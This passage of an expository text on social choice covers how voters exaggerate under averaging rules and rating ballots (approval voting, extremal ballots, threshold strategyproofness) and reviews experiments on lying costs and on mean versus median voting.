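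Aziz and colleagues study what averaging guarantees to minorities. On a scale from 0 to 1 with equal weights, if s of n people want the same value, the equilibrium average is at most 1 − s/n away from it. A third of the voters can therefore count on an outcome within two thirds of the scale from what they want, however much everyone exaggerates. Under majority rule, even a group of 49 per cent has no such guarantee. In one of their examples, four of six people want 0, one wants 0.8 and one wants 1. The median is 0, the honest average is 0.3 and the equilibrium average is 1/3, so exaggeration leaves the two people in the minority slightly better off than honesty would.

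If a person's satisfaction falls in proportion to their distance from the outcome, the median gives the highest total satisfaction, and the guarantee reduces that total. Aziz and colleagues find that evenly spaced phantoms always achieve at least 83 per cent of the best possible total, and that no rule with the same guarantee has a better worst case. The worst case is a vote in which about 71 per cent want 0 and 29 per cent want 1.

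### How many, but not how much

People often choose the mean over the median because it reflects how far apart opinions are. Renault and Trannoy make this precise by showing that, with equal weights, averaging people's true peaks is the only rule that meets two conditions. If everyone has the same peak, the rule must choose it, and if two people's peaks move by the same amount in opposite directions, the outcome must not change.

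Once people exaggerate, the condition about opposite changes fails. Suppose Jonas comes to want 22.5 degrees instead of 22, and Marta 23.5 instead of 24. The honest average remains 21.6, but the thermostat goes from 22 to 22.5, because Jonas is the moderate person whose preference sets the temperature. If instead only Marta changes her mind, from 24 to 30 degrees, the honest average rises by 1.2 degrees but the thermostat doesn't move, because she was already asking for 30.

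The outcome still depends on how many people want more. In the town where 60 per cent of voters favour Hebrew schools and 40 per cent favour Arabic schools, each voter who changes sides shifts a little money under the mean rule, whereas under majority rule nothing changes until the larger group loses its majority.

But we can learn very little about the honest average from the count. Suppose a large vote settles at 0.4, with 40 per cent of the ballots at 1 and 60 per cent at 0. If the 40 per cent wanted 0.4 and the rest wanted 0, the honest average would be 0.16. If the 40 per cent wanted 1 and the rest wanted 0.4, it would be 0.64.

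## Rating several options: when scales turn into yes-or-no votes

Under the mean rule, the average of the reports is the decision. Committees and online polls often have people score several options instead, and the option with the highest total wins. Political scientists call this score voting or evaluative voting. If the only scores are 0 and 1, it becomes approval voting, in which people say yes or no to each option. In *Approval Voting*, Weber recalls that he proposed that system after two elections in which similar candidates split the vote. In one, the 1970 US Senate race in New York, a Conservative won with 39 per cent.

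Suppose a city asks its 100,000 voters to rate three plans for an empty site from 0 to 10. Marta, who wanted a warmer office, values a library at 10, a swimming pool at 7 and a car park at 0, so those would be her honest ratings. The gaps between these values show intensity, meaning how much she prefers one option to another. She prefers the pool to the car park by 7 points and the library to the pool by 3.

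### Only close races matter

Marta cares which plan wins, so her ballot helps her only if it changes the winner. If the library finishes 5,000 points ahead of the others, or 5,000 behind, her ballot can't change the result, so she has no reason in those cases to prefer one ballot to another. She should therefore fill in the form as if two plans were within ten points of each other, however unlikely that is.

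Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, concedes that it may seem unrealistic for people to base their choices on such rare events. But he points out that after George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, many Americans called the state's 97,421 Ralph Nader voters irrational for ignoring the chance of a near-tie between Bush and Al Gore. Other theorists also assume that voters are strategic but don't expect them to calculate the true chances of such events. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) lists several of these models.

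Suppose the pool and the library are the front-runners in a large vote. If Marta rates the library 10 and the pool 7, she changes the winner only if everyone else has put the pool ahead by less than three points. Rating the pool 0 instead lets her overturn any lead below ten points. Each extra point between her two ratings lets her overturn one more possible lead, and these neighbouring leads are almost equally likely. If the pool's lead follows a bell curve centred on 1,000 points with a standard deviation of 1,000, a lead of ten points is less than 1 per cent more likely than a lead of one.

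The tenth point is therefore worth practically as much to Marta as the first, and her expected payoff is linear in each rating. A straight line on a bounded scale is highest at one end, so 0 or 10 is among the best ratings for any option. A rating in between is equally good only if the line is flat. *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) bases its model of large elections on this linearity.

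### The library, the pool and the car park

Marta should give the library 10 and the car park 0 whatever she expects from other voters, since a point for her favourite can only help her and a point for her least favourite can only hurt her. The pool is harder. Let c be the chance that one extra point for the pool makes it win instead of the car park, and let l be the chance that the same point makes it win instead of the library. The first event gains her 7 and the second costs her 3, so each point she gives the pool is worth

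7c − 3l.

She should give the pool full marks if this is positive and zero if it is negative.

| What Marta expects | c : l | 7c − 3l is proportional to | Best rating for the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All close races are equally likely | 1 : 1 | 4 | 10 |
| The library and the pool are in front | 1 : 7 | −14 | 0 |
| The pool and the car park are in front | 7 : 1 | 46 | 10 |
| The two races exactly balance | 3 : 7 | 0 | any |

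Raising a 7 to a 10 is exaggeration in the same sense as asking for 30 degrees. Lowering it to 0 is odder, because Marta likes the pool but gives it the same rating as a car park she doesn't want. In that case she exaggerates the gap between the pool and the library.

The first row of the table describes a voter who knows nothing about the others. Janson and Smith (2024), in *Better-than-average uniform random variables and Eulerian numbers*, show that in an approval vote, such a voter should approve every option worth more than the average of all the options. Marta's average is 5.67, so she should approve the pool. They also work out how many options a voter would approve if each value were equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. With four options, the voter would approve two in two thirds of cases, one in a sixth of cases, and three in the remaining sixth.

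A voter who knows something about how the others will vote can approve each option they value more than the expected value of the winner. That rule usually works, but Janson and Smith give a counterexample. A voter values three candidates at 10, 6 and 0. Exactly half of the others approve the first but not the second, the other half approve the second but not the first, and each of them tosses a coin to decide whether to approve the third. The expected value of the winner is 4, so the rule says to approve the first two, but that leaves the two tied and the expected value still at 4. Approving only the first breaks the tie and raises the expected value to 5.

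To follow Laslier's rule, a voter only has to guess which two options will come first and second. The voter approves every option they prefer to the likely winner and none they like less, and approves the likely winner itself only if they prefer it to its main rival. If the library leads, Marta gives the pool 0, and if the car park leads, she gives it 10. Laslier proves that this is the best response in a large approval vote in which each vote has a small chance of going unrecorded. In such a vote, near-ties between two options are far more likely than near-ties among three, and a trailing option's most likely close race is with the leader.

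### Extremal ballots

Marta's honest ballot of 10, 7, 0 is a weighted average of two cruder ballots, with 70 per cent of the weight on 10, 10, 0 and 30 per cent on 10, 0, 0. Because expected payoffs are linear, the honest ballot's value to her is the same weighted average of the other two ballots' values, so it can't exceed the larger of them.

Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, turn this observation into a theorem about additive voting rules, under which voters give points to options and the highest total wins. They call a ballot extremal if it does not give every option the same number of points, which would be like abstaining, and is not a mixture of other ballots that the rule allows. Three options and whole-number ratings from 0 to 10 allow 1,331 ballots. Eleven of them amount to abstaining, 1,314 are mixtures, and the remaining six are extremal, giving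 10 to one or two of the options and 0 to the rest.

The theorem is that two additive rules are strategically equivalent in large elections if their extremal ballots are the same up to rescaling. Every equilibrium under one rule has a counterpart under the other, with the same likely winners and the same beliefs about close races. The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose that in some equilibrium a group of voters casts a mixed ballot such as 10, 7, 0. Since it is a best response and its value is an average, the two ballots that make it up must be equally good for them.
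2. Let 70 per cent of the group cast 10, 10, 0 and 30 per cent cast 10, 0, 0 instead. The totals stay the same, so the beliefs about close races stay the same, and nobody else has a reason to change their ballot.
3. After every mixed ballot has gone, replace each 10 with a 1. This divides all the totals by ten and leaves their order unchanged.

The last step produces an approval vote. Scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100 therefore have the same equilibria, in this sense, as a yes-or-no question about each option. The theorem also covers cumulative voting, where each person divides a fixed number of points among the options. The extremal ballots put all the points on one option, so cumulative voting is equivalent to an ordinary election where each person has one vote.

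These results are about strategic voters, but in field trials of rating ballots many people use the middle of the scale. Some reformers see that as a reason to get rid of the scale, because it gives people who exaggerate more influence than people who don't. *Generalizations of Divisor Methods to Approval and Score Voting* (2017) reports this argument but still favours score voting for electing state officials.

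### What the ratings no longer record

With only two options, each voter does best by giving the top rating to the one they prefer and the bottom rating to the other, without having to predict which race will be close. Suppose 51 per cent of voters value plan A at 6 and plan B at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, while 49 per cent value A at 0 and B at 10. Honest ratings would average 3.06 for A and 7.45 for B, but if everyone exaggerates, A wins by 5.1 to 4.9. Weber considers a similar electorate and concludes that the option the majority slightly prefers must win a single election in which people vote in their own interest.

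The loss is smaller in a more typical electorate. Honest ratings would choose the option with the highest average value, and Weber calculates how much of that option's advantage over a randomly chosen one a voting system keeps. He assumes that voters' values are independent and evenly spread and that voters know nothing about one another. In a large electorate with three options, approval voting keeps 87.5 per cent of the advantage. With two options, every system keeps about 82 per cent.

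Voters who do have information can settle on very different results. In an example from Myerson and Weber, 30 per cent of voters value three candidates at 10, 9 and 0, another 30 per cent value them at 9, 10 and 0, and the other 40 per cent at 0, 0 and 10. Honest ratings would average 5.7 for each of the first two candidates and 4 for the third. Approval voting has three equilibria here, and in two of them one of the first two candidates wins. In the third, voters in the first two groups think a close race between their two favourites is nine times as likely as a close race between either of them and the third candidate. Approving their second favourite as well then gains them nothing on balance, and only a third of them do it. Each candidate ends up with 40 per cent approval, so the third has a real chance of winning even though 60 per cent of voters value that candidate at 0. By the theorem,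 a ten-point scale would allow the same outcome.

Laslier proves that when an approval vote in a large electorate has an equilibrium without ties, the winner is the option that a majority prefers to each of the others. Durand, Macé and Núñez explain that the same prediction in Myerson and Weber's model depends on strong assumptions about voters' beliefs, such as that two-way ties are infinitely more likely than three-way ties. *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson games* (2019) finds that these assumptions fail in every stable equilibrium of a three-candidate model in which the number of voters is random. Predictions about who will win are therefore less certain than the claim that voters will have a reason to use the ends of the scale, which follows from linearity alone.

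### A committee of seven

Nuñez and Laslier show with an example that the theorem fails in small groups. Seven committee members rate projects A, B and C from 0 to 2, and a lottery breaks ties. Ines values B at 6, C at 1 and A at 0. Without her ballot, A has 6 points, C has 5, and B has 2 plus Piotr's rating, which he picks at random from 0, 1 and 2 because he is indifferent. Ines gives B her full 2 points and must decide how many to give C.

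| Her rating for C | If Piotr gives B 0 or 1 | If Piotr gives B 2 | Expected value to Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A wins (0) | A and B tie (3) | 1 |
| 1 | A and C tie (0.5) | all three tie (2.33) | 1.11 |
| 2 | C wins (1) | C wins (1) | 1 |

The middle rating is her only best response. If her payoff were linear, a 1 would be worth the average of a 0 and a 2, which is 1, but it is worth 1.11. Her first point for C stops A from winning outright and loses her little, while her second takes away B's only chance. One point can matter much more than the next in a committee, but in a city of 100,000 voters neighbouring points matter almost equally, so there is almost no reason to give a middle rating. A finer scale may not change much even in small groups, where the working paper *Overstating* finds that adding grades has no significant effect on which options can win.

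### How this differs from the thermostat

Larger groups lead to more extreme reports under both the mean rule and rating votes, but for different reasons. Under the mean rule, the less weight Marta has, the more she needs to exaggerate. In a large rating vote, her best ballot is extreme because her chance of changing the winner rises steadily with each point. Halving her weight halves the value of every point, so her best ballot stays the same.

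A single report also affects the outcome differently under the two rules. With 100,000 equal voters, raising one report from 0 to 1 under the mean rule always moves the outcome by a hundred-thousandth of the scale. In the vote on the empty site, changing one ballot almost always has no effect, but very occasionally it replaces a car park with a library. In the two-candidate model of *Altruism and Voting*, the chance of casting a decisive vote is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of voters, when the candidates' levels of support are uncertain. Average influence then shrinks at the same rate as under the mean rule. When the levels of support are known, the chance falls exponentially as n grows, unless they imply a tie.

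Moderate reports can also be more common in a rating vote than under the mean rule, where Li and colleagues find at most one when all peaks differ. In the third equilibrium of Myerson and Weber's example, 60 per cent of the voters are indifferent about how to rate their second favourite, so on a finer scale they could all give it a middling score.

One ballot rarely changes the result of a large vote, so a small change to the rule may be enough to make honesty worthwhile. *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations* (Nuñez and Pivato, 2019) shows how to add randomness to any voting rule so that everyone does best by voting honestly. If the population is large enough, the outcome is almost certain to be the one the original rule would have chosen from the same honest ballots.

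## Does exaggeration cost nothing? Tiny gains against tiny costs

Marta's gain from asking for 30 degrees shrinks with every colleague who joins the office. If writing down a false number bothers her even a little, and just as much in an office of any size, the discomfort outweighs the gain once the office is large enough. The case for asking for 30 degrees in an office of five thousand assumed that she would gain slightly and lose nothing.

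### The size of the gain

Suppose Lena wants cycle lanes to get 80 per cent of her city's road budget, and the average will come out at 50 per cent if she reports what she wants. On a scale from 0 to 1, her peak is 0.8 and the outcome is 0.5. By reporting 1 instead, she raises the average by 0.2/n. With a squared loss, her loss falls from 0.3² to (0.3 − 0.2/n)², a gain of

0.12/n − 0.04/n².

The second term hardly matters except in a small group, so the gain is about 0.12/n, or 0.00000012 in a city of a million voters.

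To put that number in money, suppose Lena would pay $1,000 to move the outcome from 0.5 to 0.8. Reporting 1 would then be worth $249 to her in a group of five, $13 in a group of 100, and 0.13 cents in a city of a million.

Few voters could gain much more by exaggerating than she does. A person with peak p above the outcome y gains about 2(p − y)(1 − p)/n by reporting 1, which is greatest when the peak is halfway between the outcome and the end of the scale. With the outcome at 0.5, the maximum gain is 0.125/n. Someone whose peak is 0.95 gains only 0.045/n because they have little room to exaggerate, and someone whose peak is 0.55 gains the same amount because the outcome is already close to their peak.

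### A small cost of misreporting

Now give Lena a slight dislike of misreporting, which grows with the square of the distance between her report r and her peak p. Her total loss is

(y − p)² + k(r − p)²,

where k measures how much she minds. If she raises her report by a small amount d, the outcome rises by d/n. This lowers the first term by about 2(p − y)d/n and raises the second by about 2k(r − p)d. She should stop where these are equal, at

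r = p + (p − y)/(nk),

or at the end of the scale if that number falls outside it. The size of the group is now in the denominator. When exaggeration is free, a smaller say leads to a larger exaggeration, but for any fixed k above zero, exaggeration eventually shrinks as the group grows.

If k = 0.01, writing 1 instead of 0.8 costs Lena 0.0004, or $4.44 at her prices. In a group of 100, nk is 1 and the formula gives about 1.1, so she reports 1. In a city of a million, nk is 10,000 and she reports 0.80003.

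The outcome y in the formula includes her own report. Writing y₀ for the outcome if she is honest, her exaggeration works out as

r − p = n(p − y₀) / (1 + kn²).

When k = 0, this is the familiar best response, and exaggeration grows in proportion to n. When k is positive, exaggeration grows until n reaches 1/√k, which is 10 people when k = 0.01, and then declines. Lena's report reaches the top of the scale at too small an n for the growth to show, so the table adds Tom, whose peak is 0.51. The outcome is 0.5 if either of them reports honestly.

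| Voters | Lena, lying free | Lena, k = 0.01 | Tom, lying free | Tom, k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.511 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.80003 | 1 | 0.510001 |

The two columns are consistent. In a group of any size, people exaggerate as if lying were free if the cost is small enough, but in a large group it has to be very small. For Lena to report 1 in the city of a million, k would have to be below about 0.0000015, which means writing 1 instead of 0.8 would have to bother her less than losing a fifteenth of a cent.

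If everyone has the same k, nobody's report is more than 1/(nk) from their peak, so the equilibrium average is also within 1/(nk) of the honest average. With k = 0.01 and a million voters, the two averages differ by at most a ten-thousandth of the scale.

With a squared cost, very small lies cost almost nothing, so Lena still exaggerates slightly in the city. Some people may instead mind a small lie as much as a large one. If any misreport costs Lena a flat $1, she reports 1 in groups of up to about 1,300 and exactly 0.8 in larger ones.

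Small side motives can also determine how people vote in ordinary elections. In *Sincere Voting in Large Elections*, Damiano, Li and Suen (2011) study a two-candidate race in which a close result triggers a costly recount, so a vote can matter by causing or preventing a recount as well as by changing the winner. They show that in a large election the wish to avoid a recount can become a voter's main consideration and lead them to vote sincerely on their own information. That wish weakens too as the electorate grows, since one vote rarely causes a recount. Lena's discomfort doesn't weaken, so it is even more likely to outweigh her other motives.

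### Rules that leave little to gain

Some theorists have proposed a weaker standard than strategyproofness for large groups, one that lets people gain a little by misreporting. Peters, Ehlers and Storcken (2004), in *Threshold Strategy-Proofness*, call a rule threshold strategy-proof if, once the group is large enough, nobody can gain more than some small amount by voting for anything but their favourite outcome. They assume that small changes in the outcome make only small differences to people, and prove that a rule that treats everyone alike meets this standard exactly when each person's influence shrinks to zero as the group grows.

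Under the mean rule, nobody can gain much by exaggerating. One person among n voters can move the average by at most 1/n. On a scale from 0 to 1, moving the outcome changes a squared loss by at most twice the distance moved, so nobody can gain more than 2/n. With 2,000 voters, nobody can gain more than 0.001.

Peters and colleagues also prove that, with at least five people, the mean rule is the only rule that reaches this standard with the fewest people possible, among rules that treat everyone alike and choose any outcome that everyone votes for. The mean does so well on a single scale because it spreads influence evenly. If n people all report 0 and then switch to 1 one at a time, the outcome has to get from 0 to 1 in n steps, so at least one step must be 1/n or more. Under the mean rule every step is exactly 1/n, and no rule can have a smaller largest step.

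The median does badly here, even though it is strategyproof for people with single-peaked preferences. Suppose 50 people report 0.1, another 50 report 0.5, and the last person likes 0.9 best, 0.1 second best and 0.5 least. If the last person honestly reports 0.9, the median is 0.5, but if they report 0.1, it is 0.1. They would gain just as much from this lie with 50 million people on each side. Choosing between the mean and the median on grounds of honesty therefore depends on whether one worries more about the large gains unusual people can get by lying under the median or the tiny gains nearly everyone can get under the mean.

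Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish proposed a similar standard in 2019, called strategy-proofness in the large. A rule meets it if, in a large group, honesty is close to the best a person can do when the other reports are drawn at random from a distribution that gives every possible report some chance. The mean rule meets this standard too, because the limit of 2/n holds whatever the others report.

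These standards limit how much each person can gain by exaggerating, but not how far the outcome moves if everyone exaggerates for a tiny gain. In a large group, exaggeration can still shift the average by up to a quarter of the scale. If lying has no downside, even a gain of 0.13 cents is reason enough to lie. So a proof that the gains are small should reassure an organiser only if people have another reason to be honest.

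The weakest such reason is a preference for honesty that only breaks ties. Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, call people partially honest if they tell the truth whenever it leads to an outcome at least as good for them as lying would. Suppose at least three people each announce everyone's preferences, and an announcement decides the outcome if all of them, or all but one, make it. If everyone announces the same lie, a partially honest person can switch to the truth without changing the outcome, so the lie is not an equilibrium. Dutta and Sen prove that one such person is enough to make a very wide range of decision rules workable, although they mostly assume that the participants know one another's preferences.

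Under the mean rule, this kind of honesty has almost no effect because every change in a report moves the outcome. Lena always gains by reporting 1 instead of 0.8, even if only by 0.00000012, so she is never indifferent between the two. Dutta and Sen say their mechanism works because it is relatively unresponsive to any one person's message. They also discuss work by Matsushima in which people suffer a small loss from lying, which is closer to what an organiser using the mean rule would need.

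Honesty as a tie-breaker has more effect in an ordinary vote, where a single ballot usually changes nothing. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) describes earlier work on "truth-biased" voters, who vote for their favourite unless they strictly gain by voting for someone else. Assuming this bias removes many absurd equilibria, such as one in which everybody votes for the candidate they like least and nobody can change the result alone. In the vote on the empty site, if Marta were truth-biased and knew that the library was 5,000 points ahead, she would rate honestly. If she thought there was any chance of a close race, she would exaggerate, because the expected gain would be positive.

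### How much people dislike lying

So the prediction for large groups depends on whether people will give up real gains to be honest. Many will, at least in the laboratory. In a common experiment, people roll a die in private, report the number, and receive money in proportion to what they report. The experimenters can't tell whether any one person lied, but they know what honest people would report on average.

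Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 people in 47 countries. If the highest possible payment is $1, honest people would take home 50 cents on average, and people who cared only about money would take $1. The actual average was 62 cents, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The pattern was similar in the studies where the money came from another participant instead of the experimenter.

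The stakes in these studies ranged from a few cents to $50, yet higher stakes hardly changed how much people lied. This is good evidence against the premise that exaggeration is free, but also against a simple version of the model, in which everyone weighs the gain from lying against a modest cost k. In that case, people should lie a lot for $50 and hardly at all for a few cents. The data look more like a mixture of people who resist even a large gain and people who lie for a small one.

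If some voters exaggerate freely and others tell the truth, exaggeration would never die out in large votes, however small the gain became. In the earlier town, the honest average for cycle lanes was 0.333, and universal exaggeration raised it to 0.382. If a quarter of the voters there exaggerated freely, whatever their views, and the rest told the truth, the average would settle at 0.352.

The result is worse if people's honesty depends on their opinion. Suppose everyone who wants more than the outcome exaggerates freely, while everyone who wants less is honest. The average then rises to 0.436, further from the honest average than when everybody exaggerates, because nobody exaggerates in the other direction. An organiser who persuades only some people to be honest may therefore make the outcome less representative.

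Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why people tell the truth. People over-reported less when a computer made the random draw, which let the researchers see later who had lied, than when the draw was private. When the researchers raised the chance of drawing the better-paid result from 10 to 60 per cent, the share of people who falsely reported it rose by almost 30 percentage points. Claiming that result looked less suspicious because it was now more common. Changing what people believed about others' reports did not significantly change their behaviour. Of the many explanations the researchers tested, only those combining a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest fitted all the results.

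The wish to be seen as honest probably restrains voters less, since nobody can check what share of the road budget Lena really wants, and an exaggerated report attracts no attention where many people sincerely hold extreme views. The wish may still affect how people exaggerate. In nearly all the six-outcome experiments, people reported the second-highest result more often than expected by chance, presumably because some liars avoided the most suspicious number. A voter with the same worry might write 9 out of 10 where the theory predicts 10.

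### Why people may exaggerate anyway

When a form asks how good a plan is from 0 to 10, there may be no fact about whether Marta's opinion is a 7 or a 9. A die, by contrast, shows a definite number, and someone who reports a different one knows they have lied. A request for a temperature is similar to the die, since 24 degrees means the same to everyone. Yes-or-no votes can be as unclear as ratings. *Fully Sincere Voting* notes that in an approval vote with three options, it is unclear whether a voter should approve only their favourite or their top two, which makes it hard even to state what strategyproofness would require.

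To build this into the model, suppose Lena considers any report from 0.7 to 0.9 honest and minds only reports outside that range. In the city of a million, she will report almost exactly 0.9 if she expects an outcome below her peak, and almost exactly 0.7 if she expects one above it. As the group grows, her exaggeration shrinks only until her report reaches the edge of the range she considers honest.

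The effect of exaggeration on the outcome can be modest. If 70 per cent of a city want 0.3 and 30 per cent want 0.9, the honest average is 0.48. If everyone exaggerates by a margin of 0.1, the two groups report 0.2 and 1, and the average is 0.44. If exaggerating had no downside, they would report 0 and 1, and the average would fall to 0.3. The margin is wider on vaguer scales, so people should exaggerate less when rating temperature than when rating quality.

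An extreme report sometimes involves no lie. Renault and Trannoy observe that French firms, especially small ones, typically gave their whole training tax to a single institution, though they could have split it and each small firm's share of the total was tiny. They see this as consistent with their prediction of extreme reports. But each firm was stating where its own money should go, not how the country should divide the whole tax, so a firm that picked one college said nothing false. Making one payment was also probably less work than making five.

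People may also overestimate their influence. In the model with k = 0.01, Lena reports 1 if she believes her weight is at least about one in 150. In a city of a million, she would have to overestimate her weight by a factor of more than 6,000. Such a large error is implausible if she calculates her weight, but she may never do so. If she learned to exaggerate in committees and small offices, she may do the same on a city ballot out of habit.

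A more interesting possibility is that people ask what everyone like them should do. Suppose 20,000 of the million voters, 2 per cent, want exactly what Lena wants, and she chooses her report as if choosing for all of them. Her formula becomes

r = p + q(p − y)/k,

where q is the like-minded share of the voters. The size of the city has dropped out. With q = 0.02 and k = 0.01, she reports 1, and would do so in a country of a hundred million. An organisation that tells its members how to fill in the form can have the same effect, even on members who would never have thought of exaggerating.

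Thinking on behalf of others can also favour honesty. Alger and Laslier (2021), in *Homo moralis goes to the voting booth*, model voters who partly follow the philosopher Immanuel Kant's idea of acting as one would want everyone to act. Even a modest amount of this morality helps voters coordinate and makes elections better at combining what different voters know. The idea carries over to averaging, although their model doesn't cover it. Lena has a reason to exaggerate if she imagines that only cyclists will follow her example, but she may see little point if she imagines that her opponents will too, since much of the exaggeration on the two sides would cancel out.

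The last reply starts from the fact that Lena votes at all. If she stayed at home, the outcome would be almost exactly the same, and even an exaggerated report improves it for her by only a third of a cent. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* also describes "lazy" voters, who find voting a slight inconvenience and abstain when they can't affect the result. In the typical equilibrium of such a model, all but one person abstain. People who take ten minutes to fill in a ballot in a city of a million must have another motive, such as duty, habit or the satisfaction of saying what they stand for.

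A sense of duty might make them honest. But if they vote to express themselves, giving the top mark to a cause they love, or a zero to one they hate, may be more satisfying than writing 0.8. Suppose each unit added to Lena's report gives her a satisfaction of b. Her best report is then

r = p + (p − y)/(nk) + b/(2k).

The middle term shrinks toward zero as the city grows, but the last one remains. With k = 0.01 and b = 0.004, she reports 1 whatever the city's size. At the dollar values she assigns, writing 1 instead of 0.8 gives her about $9 of satisfaction and $4.44 of discomfort.

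Expressive and strategic voters may cast identical ballots, but they respond differently to predictions of the outcome. Suppose a reliable poll predicts that cycle lanes will get 90 per cent. If Lena is strategic and doesn't mind exaggerating, she should switch her vote from 1 to 0, because 90 per cent is more than she wants. If she is voting to show her support for cycling, the poll gives her no reason to change her ballot.

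## What people do in experiments and in real votes by average

Nobody can tell from Lena's ballot whether she exaggerated, because only she knows how much of the road budget she wants for cycle lanes. In laboratory experiments, economists get around this by assigning each participant a peak, paying them more the closer the group's outcome comes to it, and comparing their vote with that peak.

### Groups of five

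Louis and colleagues ran an experiment with 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each of 80 rounds, a computer sorted the students into new groups of five and gave everyone in a group a different peak between 1 and 100. Each student voted for a whole number in the same range and earned 100 points minus the distance between the outcome and their peak. Everyone could see all five peaks. For a little over 20 seconds, they could also see one another's votes change and revise their own, while the screen showed the outcome and the points each person would earn if voting stopped then.

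A third of the students voted under the mean, a third under the median, and a third under the Olympic mean, which drops the highest and lowest votes and averages the other three. The sets of peaks were the same under all three rules. In equilibrium, at least four of the five people vote for an end of the scale under the mean and the Olympic mean, while under the median everyone can safely vote for their peak.

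Most votes under the mean and the Olympic mean were at one end of the scale, while under the median most were not. The table gives average distances in points.

| Distance | Mean | Olympic mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the outcome to the equilibrium outcome | 4.63 | 6.30 | 2.30 |
| From the outcome to what honest votes would give under the same rule | 8.45 | 9.41 | 2.30 |
| From the outcome to the honest average | 8.45 | 8.21 | 11.24 |
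| From the outcome to the median peak | 16.95 | 13.26 | 2.30 |
| From the outcome to the centre of the scale | 15.63 | 20.28 | 31.05 |
| From a person's vote to their peak | 20.28 | 19.53 | 12.54 |

Under the mean and the Olympic mean, outcomes came closer to equilibrium than to what honest votes would have produced. Louis and colleagues estimate that the typical outcome was a weighted average of the two, with 77 per cent of the weight on the equilibrium and 23 per cent on the honest outcome. If the equilibrium was 60 and honest votes would have given 50, a group would end up at about 57.7. The 77 per cent is not the share of students who exaggerated, because the same weights could come from a few honest students among many who voted at the ends of the scale, or from a larger number who exaggerated only part of the way.

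Dropping the highest and lowest votes (the Olympic mean) did little to make people more honest. Votes were on average 19.5 points from the voter's peak under the Olympic mean and 20.3 under the ordinary mean, a difference that could easily be chance. Outcomes did move away from the centre and towards the median peak, as the researchers' theorem on trimmed means predicts. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), the published version of this work, also finds that trimming raises the average payoff and lowers the smallest payoff.

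The distances in the table come from atypical groups. Louis and colleagues picked sets of peaks for which the three rules should disagree, because all three should lead to nearly the same outcome when the median peak is near the centre. The median therefore looks like a worse approximation of the honest average than it might in groups chosen at random.

The students who used the median also show that people can vote far from their peak without trying to move the outcome. On average, those with the middle peak voted within three points of it, while those with the highest and lowest peaks voted 18.6 points from theirs, about as far as under the mean rule. But if the median is 40, a student with a peak of 90 gets the same outcome by voting 70, 90 or 100, and has no reason to choose carefully.

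Under the mean rule, the students exaggerated for very little money. Moving a vote by 20 points moves the average of five votes by four. That was worth five cents if the round counted towards a student's pay, and only ten of the 80 rounds did, so the expected gain was about 0.6 cents. Lena's gain in a city of a million was not much less, at 0.13 cents. However, the students could see the outcome move four points towards their peak, while Lena would never notice her effect on the budget, so an experiment with groups of five can't show what people do when their influence is that small. The students also had no lie to feel bad about, because a vote of 100 was a move in a game, not a statement of what they believed.

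### Learning to exaggerate

*A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger experiment at the University of Milano-Bicocca. The 168 students were divided into groups of 21, and each student was assigned a position on a scale from 0 to 20. Everyone then chose a number, and the group's average was the outcome, so each person had a weight of only 1/21. The instructions never mentioned voting. Half of the students knew that each position from 0 to 20 belonged to exactly one person. The other half knew only that the computer drew positions at random and that several people might share one.

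With one person at each position, honest votes and equilibrium votes both average 10, so only the individual votes can show which kind people cast. In equilibrium, the person at 10 votes 10, everyone below votes 0 and everyone above votes 20. De Sinopoli and colleagues left out the people at 0, 10 and 20, whose honest and equilibrium votes are the same. In the half that knew the positions, 44.4 per cent of the remaining votes were exactly at the predicted end, 8.9 per cent were exactly honest, and almost half were neither. Allowing for errors of one point raises the share that fits either description to 63 per cent.

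In the first five rounds, when the students never saw the outcome, only about a quarter of votes were at the predicted end, and the share did not rise from round to round. The students then played three blocks of five rounds, keeping the same position throughout each block and seeing the outcome after each round. Among those who didn't know the others' positions, the share changed as follows.

| Block with feedback | First two rounds | Last two rounds |
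|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 51% |
| Second | 39% | 60% |
| Third | 46% | 58% |

The share rose within each block and fell back when the students got new positions. Some had apparently learned what worked from one position without grasping the general principle. Among students who knew the others' positions, the share did not clearly drop between blocks, although over the whole experiment they exaggerated about as often as the rest.

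Wrong guesses about the outcome don't explain the slow start. After each of the first five votes, De Sinopoli and colleagues asked the students what they expected the others' numbers to average. Many who expected an average of 10 still voted near the centre, and some even voted for the end further from their own position. The argument for exaggeration depends on people knowing which side of the outcome they are on, but these students also had to work out how to vote once they knew.

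People near the centre exaggerated least. Students within three points of an end cast 58 per cent of their votes at the predicted end, but those one or two points from the centre cast only 23 per cent there. De Sinopoli and colleagues suggest that people near the centre lose less by failing to exaggerate. That holds only if they are unsure where the outcome will fall, because earnings fell in a straight line with distance from the outcome. A student at 9 who is confident that the outcome will be about 10 gains 0.43 points by voting 0 instead of 9, whereas a student at 2 gains only 0.10 by voting 0 instead of 2. A simpler explanation is that students near an end hardly have to change an honest vote to reach it.

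De Sinopoli and colleagues also had 84 students play the same game with the median. Exactly honest votes made up 19.6 per cent of the total, more than double the share under the mean, but feedback did not make them more common. Most people's votes have no effect on the median, so they can learn little from feedback.

### Three projects

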